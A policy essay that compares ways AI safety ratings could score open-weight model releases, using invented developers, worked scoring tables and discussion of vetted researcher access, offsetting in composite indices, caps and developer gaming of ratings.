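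Research on tampering has also relied heavily on downloadable models. FAR.AI's comparison of guarded and unguarded models and Hossain and colleagues' tests of defences both used them. A sceptic could say, with some justification, that these studies mainly help the world cope with a problem that open release created, but the results also show developers of hosted models what a thief could do with stolen weights.

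For other questions, weights aren't enough. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch for their experiments on filtering. In Stanford HAI's article, Landay gives the example of studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, which outsiders can't do with only the finished model.

Researchers also need to be able to run what they download. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 processors. Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who have it can't run it. Most of the models in Hossain and colleagues' study had 8 billion weights or fewer, less than a three-hundredth of K3's size. Releasing a small model may therefore help more researchers than releasing a flagship, although results from small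 models don't always hold for large ones.

A rater trying to value open weights' contribution to safety research would want to count the studies that needed them. Download figures are a poor substitute because they don't measure how many people used a model to study safety. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, but that figure includes downloads by businesses, hobbyists and automated systems.

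The benefit to research, like the risk, depends on which models people could already download. Because Kimi K2.5 was already available, GLM-5 probably gave researchers little that was new, just as it probably added little danger. A developer can't fairly use the older model to dismiss the risk of its release and then ignore it when claiming the benefit. However, a second model lets researchers check whether a finding applies beyond the first, while an attacker who already has one good model may gain nothing from another.

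### Could vetted access replace download?

A developer that hosts its model can give researchers more access than it gives the public. It might let approved people fine-tune its best model, use a version without refusals, or record what happens inside the model while it runs on the developer's servers. The table compares this kind of access with an ordinary API and with downloaded weights.

| Type of study | Public API | Vetted access | Downloaded weights |
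|---|---|---|---|
| Testing how the model answers | Usually enough | Enough | Enough |
| Fine-tuning it to bring out dangerous abilities | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning and allows the test | Enough, if the developer permits it | Enough |
| Examining its internals | Not enough | Possible, if the developer builds the tools | Enough |
| Repeating an experiment years later | Only while the developer keeps the same version | Only while the developer keeps the same version | Enough |
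| Tracing its behaviour to the training data | Not enough | Possible, if the developer shares the data | Not enough without the data |

Vetted access could in principle support almost all the research that downloadable weights do, and it could support more research on training data. Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies they cite used developers' public fine-tuning APIs. But OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service, which shows that researchers can lose access for reasons unrelated to safety.

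Researchers using a hosted model may also not know exactly what they are testing. Solaiman and colleagues warn that hosted models can change without notice, and that content filters in an interface can mislead researchers about the model behind it. A developer could solve both problems for approved researchers by giving them a fixed version and telling them which filters are on.

Independence is harder to provide because the developer decides who gets access. It might turn down a critic or a rival's former employee, or insist on reading a paper before publication. An outside body could choose the researchers instead, much as Özcan and colleagues suggest checking credentials before giving people the weights of models with unusual scientific value. Even then, a student without institutional backing would find it easier to download a model than to pass the check.

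Hosted developers do little to show that they offer an alternative. Wan and colleagues found that only Amazon and IBM disclosed that they give some users special access and roughly how many of those users are in universities, industry, charities and government. Five companies explained how outsiders can get free API credits, which help researchers on small budgets but don't let them see inside a model.

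An invented example shows how this should affect credit. Suppose people could do 100 useful safety studies on a new model. An ordinary API allows 60, a generous programme for vetted researchers allows 85, and publishing the weights allows 95. Publishing the weights adds 35 studies compared with an ordinary API, but only 10 compared with the programme. If the model could help someone make a weapon, those 10 studies would have to be very valuable to justify giving everyone the weights. If the model is harmless, the developer may as well publish the weights and save the cost of vetting.

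A rater should therefore give most of the research credit to a developer that offers only hosted access to its model if it runs a good access programme for outside researchers, but very little for a promise of access that no researcher has been able to use.

### Openness as a check on power

Mistral also defends openness on grounds other than research, telling Axios that "open, independently scrutinized models" are the check on the concentration of power. Landay argues similarly in Stanford HAI's article that when a few companies control the best models, they decide who can use them, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. Customers find it harder to leave a company as more of their data and history builds up there. Governments can also use access as a bargaining chip, and he cites the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

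Downloaded weights help with some of these serious concerns. If a business runs its own copy of a model, nobody can cut off its access or raise the price of using it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its examples are favourable, but a hosted service couldn't do this without a signal.

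The obvious reply is that these are benefits to society, not safety practices. A developer doesn't become more careful about biological weapons because its model is good for competition. If a safety rating gave points for every social benefit, it would also have to count cheaper medicine and better schools, and readers could no longer learn much about safety from a high score. The cassava example also needs only a small model, and a rater would have no reason to penalise releasing one.

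Mistral could answer that concentrated power is one of the dangers of AI. A company or government with sole control of a very capable system might abuse it, and outsiders might not notice when the system fails. Raters who count such dangers could consistently give credit for reducing them, but the credit should depend on evidence that a release does reduce them, as with any other claim about risk.

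Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, had open weights. But closed providers took 96% of model revenue on the site between May and September 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the public. Still, open models seem to give people a real choice without yet taking much income from the companies that Mistral worries about. Seven of the eight open models were built in China. Landay warns that the world may exchange one set of closed laboratories for another if "open" means only "downloadable".

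Mistral's phrase also includes the words "independently scrutinized". Publishing weights allows scrutiny, but somebody has to do it, and the developer can make it easier or harder. Mistral's record on this is weak. Wan and colleagues gave it no points for disclosing risks, and its total score fell by 37 points in a year, more than any other company's. They scored Medium 3, a hosted model, and Mistral had stopped submitting its own report, so the fall doesn't measure how Mistral treats its open models. But the Future of Life Institute's findings on the open-weight Large 3 were no better.

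### Credit for the release or for the work around it

Suppose two developers publish equally capable models. The first posts the weights with a short licence. The second also posts copies saved at several stages of training, a description of the data, and its safety tests with the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Researchers can do far more with the second model, because they can study how an ability develops during training and check the developer's claims. Yet the first developer could get much the same credit as the second under the Future of Life Institute's favourable entries for "de facto deep access".

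Most of the credit should go to the extra work, because it separates a developer that helps outsiders find problems from one that publishes weights to attract customers. This work is rare, even among open-weight developers. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM, of the thirteen companies, released code for training and running its model, and that outsiders could repeat only IBM's risk tests. Casper and colleagues argue that managing the risks of open models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

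Hosted developers can do much of this work too. Writer, which doesn't publish its weights, scored 72 for transparency, higher than four of the five open-weight developers. Credit for documentation and repeatable tests therefore doesn't favour either kind of release. Eight of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and Google, publicly described how they protect their weights in enough detail to earn the point, though companies sometimes object that describing their security would weaken it.

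Releasing the weights should still earn some credit because it lets outsiders check whether the developer's documents describe the model accurately. With a hosted model, they have to take that on trust, even if the documents are excellent. A rater could give this credit for any access deep enough to study the model's internals, whether researchers get it through a download or a vetted programme. A hypothetical 10-point criterion might give 3 points for such access, 4 for repeatable safety tests and 3 for an account of the data and training. A developer that posts only the weights would get 3 points, and a hosted developer with full documentation but no deep access would get 7. Either could reach 10 by adding what it lacks.

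The rater would also have to avoid crediting the same work more than once. A published test for biological risks may already earn marks under both risk assessment and information sharing, so giving it 4 points here could raise the score a third time for one report. The research criterion should count only what the report adds for outsiders, such as the code and prompts that let them rerun the test. The rater would decide separately, when choosing how to combine its criteria, whether any of these points can offset a deduction for a dangerous release.

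## Five scoring rules compared

Suppose a rater has given three developers 60 points out of 100 each, before considering how they distribute their models. Developer A hosts its model and has a sound rule for deciding when to publish weights. Developer B removes the refusals from a copy of its model, trains the copy for dangerous tasks, finds that it stays below the danger threshold, and publishes the original weights. Developer C publishes a model without testing it. Outside testers later find that C's model is above the threshold, though people could already download a similar one.

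The table shows what the three developers would score under five different rules.

| Rule | What the rater does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat deduction | Takes 20 points for publishing weights | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold deduction | Takes 20 points if the published model is above the threshold | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Marginal-risk deduction | Takes up to 20 points, depending on how much danger the release adds | 60 | 60 | 55 |
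| Decision score | Adds or takes 10 points for how the developer decided | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Separate reporting | Leaves the safety score alone and reports openness beside it | 60 | 60 | 60 |

C loses only 5 points under the marginal-risk rule because, in this example, the older model already gave attackers three quarters of the dangerous help they can get from C's:

20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5.

If C had been the first to publish such a model, it would have lost all 20 points and scored 40.

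### What the scores reflect

The flat deduction depends only on whether the weights are public, so B scores the same as C despite B's tests and much safer model. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) discusses a similar problem in ranking countries, and the same arithmetic applies to companies. An index that adds up separate criteria assumes that they don't interact. The handbook gives air pollution as a counterexample, because several acidifying gases together do much more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

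Open weights and dangerous capability interact in the same way, since losing safeguards matters only if the model is dangerous. Unlike a flat deduction, the threshold deduction accounts for this interaction, because C loses points only for having both open weights and dangerous capability.

However, the threshold deduction doesn't reflect how careful a developer was. If C's untested model had turned out to be harmless, C would have scored 60, the same as B. The marginal-risk deduction has the same fault. C lost 5 points for the danger it added, and would have lost the same 5 if it had tested the model thoroughly and published it anyway.

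Under the decision score, A and B both get 70 although they made opposite choices, which is reasonable because each had good reasons. C loses 10 points for publishing without tests, whether its model is harmless or the most dangerous one anybody can download, so readers learn little from a score of 50 about which models are dangerous.

Separate reporting gives all three developers the same safety score. A reader can see that the weights of B's and C's models are public, but has to find out elsewhere that only C's model is dangerous.

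### If B's tests are wrong

Now suppose B's tests missed something, and its model is really above the threshold. Outsiders discover this a year after the release. As with C, a similar model was already available.

| Rule | B's score before the discovery | B's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat deduction | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold deduction | 60 | 40 |
| Marginal-risk deduction | 60 | 55 |
| Decision score | 70 | 70 if the tests were sound, 50 if they were careless |
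| Separate reporting | 60 | 60 |

Because the flat deduction treats every release as dangerous, B's score was already low before anyone knew about the danger. That makes the rule look best here, but it also lowers the scores of developers that have missed nothing. Suppose one of ten developers like B has missed a danger. The flat rule wrongly takes 20 points from each of the other nine, or 180 points in all, while the threshold rule wrongly leaves 20 points with the one that missed a danger. The two rules are equally good only if a rater considers a point wrongly left nine times as bad as a point wrongly taken.

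Raters would do better to deduct points for the chance of a mistake than for the release itself, as some might want to do because nobody can recall the weights. If the chance were one in ten, developer B would lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 points at release and score 58, then fall to 40 if someone found the danger.

The decision score should stay at 70 if B used good methods and couldn't have foreseen the error. That is fair to B, but it lets a developer keep a high score while people use its dangerous model. Anyone who takes the 70 as a rating of the model will be misled.

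### How averaging cancels a deduction

The examples so far treat a deduction as final, but when a rating averages many criteria, a high mark elsewhere can offset it. The handbook calls this "compensability". It compares an invented country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with another that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although they would be very different places to live.

Suppose C's 60 points are the average of four equally weighted categories: risk assessment, misuse prevention, governance and support for outside research. C has 60 in each. After C publishes its dangerous model, the rater lowers misuse prevention to 20, and C's average falls to 50. The rater then raises research support to 100, because outsiders can now study the model's internals. C's average becomes

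(60 + 20 + 60 + 100) ÷ 4 = 60.

C is back where it started. The rater has recorded the dangerous release in one category, but the overall score no longer shows it.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index lets a company offset a low score for fine-tuning safeguards by supporting outside research. The two indicators are in different domains, and the index averages its six domain scores without a cap. The OECD warns that equal weights at one level of an index can produce unequal weights at another. In this index, the research indicator shares its domain with three others, while the fine-tuning indicator shares its domain with eight. If experts weighted the indicators equally within each domain, going from an F to an A would add 0.17 to the overall score for research support, but only 0.07 for fine-tuning safeguards. A company could then gain more than twice as much from funding and mentoring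 researchers and giving them access as it could lose on fine-tuning safeguards.

Some offsetting makes sense. Stelling and colleagues let a company earn full marks on certain criteria by either of two routes that achieve the same thing, such as rigorously evaluating its own models or having outsiders do it. A rater could likewise accept very durable data filtering in place of filters on a server, because both prevent misuse. Research access mostly serves another purpose, so it's a poor substitute for either. It may eventually help people build better defences, but a rater should wait for evidence of that before giving credit for it.

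### Caps and minimum requirements

A rater can keep research credit from offsetting the penalty for a dangerous release by changing how the category scores are combined. The table shows the results of five methods for combining C's four category scores. The cap limits a developer's total to 40 if it scores below 30 on misuse prevention. Under the minimum requirement, any developer below 30 in that category fails.

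| Method | Before release | After release | With research credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 46 | 52 |
| Lowest category | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Average with a cap | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Minimum requirement | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so one low score pulls the total down more than it would in an ordinary average. In the handbook's example, the uneven country gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. Raising a low score also adds more to the total than raising a high score by the same amount. If C, with its research credit, raised misuse prevention by 10 points, its geometric mean would rise by about 5.5, compared with 2.0 for the same increase in risk assessment. Under an ordinary average, either would add 2.5.

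But a geometric mean only reduces offsetting, and C still gets back 6 of the 14 points it lost. The OECD says that neither kind of mean is suitable if the person building the index has decided that a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another. A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, six of the nine companies have an F in at least one domain. If each F counted as zero, all six, including Meta and Mistral, would get the same overall score of zero.

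Caps and minimum requirements completely prevent good scores elsewhere from offsetting a failing, but only for the failings that the rater thought to include. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) tests thirteen methods on ten invented countries. One country scores zero on both environmental measures but well on income, education and life expectancy. It ranks eighth on a simple average, but a veto on any country scoring below 0.2 on either environmental measure excludes it. A country with full marks for the environment and zero for life expectancy, education and income still passes, because the veto doesn't cover those measures.

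A rater would make the same mistake by capping scores for publishing dangerous weights but not for hosting an equally dangerous model without filters. The cap should apply to any developer that fails to prevent serious misuse, however it distributes the model.

Caps have other drawbacks. With a cap of 40, a developer that averages 75 and one that averages 45 both get 40, so neither can raise its score by improving its governance. Small differences near the trigger also matter too much. If two developers both average 60, but one scores 29 for misuse prevention and the other 31, they end up 20 points apart. It would be sensible to apply the cap only when the evidence of danger is strong, and to show the uncapped average beside the capped score so that developers still get credit for other improvements.

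### The evidence each rule requires

A rater can apply a flat deduction after checking Hugging Face for a minute, and can explain it in one sentence. Separate reporting is nearly as easy, at least if the openness entry covers only the weights and licence. Both rules are also easy for a developer to check.

The threshold deduction requires either worst-case test results, which few open-weight developers publish, or a default for untested models. It is still easy to explain. A developer loses points if its published model can do something dangerous.

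For the marginal-risk deduction, the rater needs the same tests for the older models and must choose a baseline. C's score depends heavily on how much help attackers already had. If the older model gave them half as much help as C's does, C would score 50 instead of 55, and if it gave them 95% as much, C would score 59. The OECD recommends recalculating an index under different plausible assumptions and reporting the range of results, though it found in 2008 that very few studies accounted for the uncertainty. A rater could print C's score as "50 to 59". That would be honest, but the rater would have to explain why a developer's safety score depends on another company's model.

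The decision score needs evidence from inside the company that outsiders rarely see: what the tests found, who saw the results, and whether anyone could have stopped the release. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues admit to a related weakness in their rating, which checks whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is any good. A company could promise outside audits, hire auditors without the necessary expertise, and still get the marks.

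### How developers might respond

There is some evidence that developers pay attention to ratings. The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half of the companies now take part, after almost no interest at first. He has an obvious stake in saying so, and xAI, which took part in earlier editions, has just stopped answering. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. None of this shows how much a 20-point deduction would change a company's decision to publish weights, which can be central to its business.

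If a flat deduction did have an effect, it would discourage all releases, including harmless ones. It would also give B no reason to test before publishing, since B gets 40 whether or not it tests. A developer could try to avoid the deduction by putting the weights behind a form, approving everyone who fills it in, and calling this restricted access, so the rater would have to check how many applicants the developer turns away.

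Under a threshold deduction, a developer that wants to publish its weights can keep 20 points by making the model safer, testing it weakly, or getting the threshold moved. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft safety framework but left them out of the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations. A rater therefore needs to set its own threshold.

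Under the marginal-risk deduction, C can raise its score from 40 to 55 just by waiting for another developer to publish first, but testing its own model doesn't raise its score. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. Such frameworks could let standards weaken together across the whole industry.

Of the five rules, only the decision score also affects how A behaves. If A had put its model online without any tests or release rule, it would have scored 50, even without publishing the weights. C could have gained 20 points by testing its model and acting on the results, for example by hosting it instead.

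A company could most easily game this rule by writing an impressive release policy and ignoring it when a launch is due. California's SB 53 may make such policies harder to ignore, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A large company could also treat $1 million as a small cost. Raters should therefore give most of the 10 points for past decisions they can check.

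Under separate reporting, releasing weights doesn't change a developer's safety score, so the rule can influence developers only if people read the openness entry. Axios' article on the Summer 2026 index gave overall grades and rankings for several companies and named the weakest category, but didn't give any company's grade in a particular domain. An openness entry might get as little attention as those domain grades did.

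### Which rule suits which purpose

The decision score is the best of the five for judging conduct. It credits B for its tests, penalizes C for skipping them, and applies the same standard to A.

A rater estimating risk can use the threshold deduction to judge whether a developer has made a dangerous model available to everyone, or the marginal-risk deduction to judge how much a particular release changed the danger. The second question matters to a government deciding whether to block a release, but it's an odd basis for a company's grade because the answer can depend so much on timing.

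Separate reporting works best for buyers and the public, who want different things from openness. A hospital that needs to keep patient records in the building may count B's public weights as an advantage, while an insurer worried about fraud may see C's as a warning. Neither can tell whether a model's weights are public from a single score in which the rater has already counted openness as good or bad. But separate reporting can't replace a risk score, because the safety scores beside the openness entry still have to show that C's model is dangerous.

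The flat deduction doesn't suit any of these purposes well. A rater could still usefully publish whether the developer can withdraw a model, without attaching points to the answer. If nobody has tested the models, a small flat deduction may be a tolerable stopgap, provided a developer can remove it by supplying good tests.

A rater could therefore publish three entries for each developer.

| Developer | Conduct (decision score) | Risk (threshold deduction) | Weights |
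|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | Hosted only |
| B | 70 | 60 | Public |
| C | 50 | 40 | Public |

(The risk column keeps the invented starting score of 60 for simplicity. A real risk score would also have to measure how dangerous A's hosted model is and how well its safeguards work.)

If the rater insists on a single number, combining the decision score with the threshold deduction gives A and B 70 points and C

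60 − 10 − 20 = 30.

C loses points twice, once for not testing the model and once because the model is dangerous. The OECD's warning about double counting would apply if the original 60 points already reflected the missing tests under risk assessment. In that case the rater should deduct for the missing tests only once. The rater would also need to cap the combined number to stop C from earning the 20 points back through research access.

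Publishing the entries separately also makes it easier to understand why ratings disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, while other ratings also counted things like safety research, and that Meta's commitments were more explicit about modelling risks and monitoring models after launch. An investor who saw only the two overall scores for Meta might think one of the raters had made a mistake.
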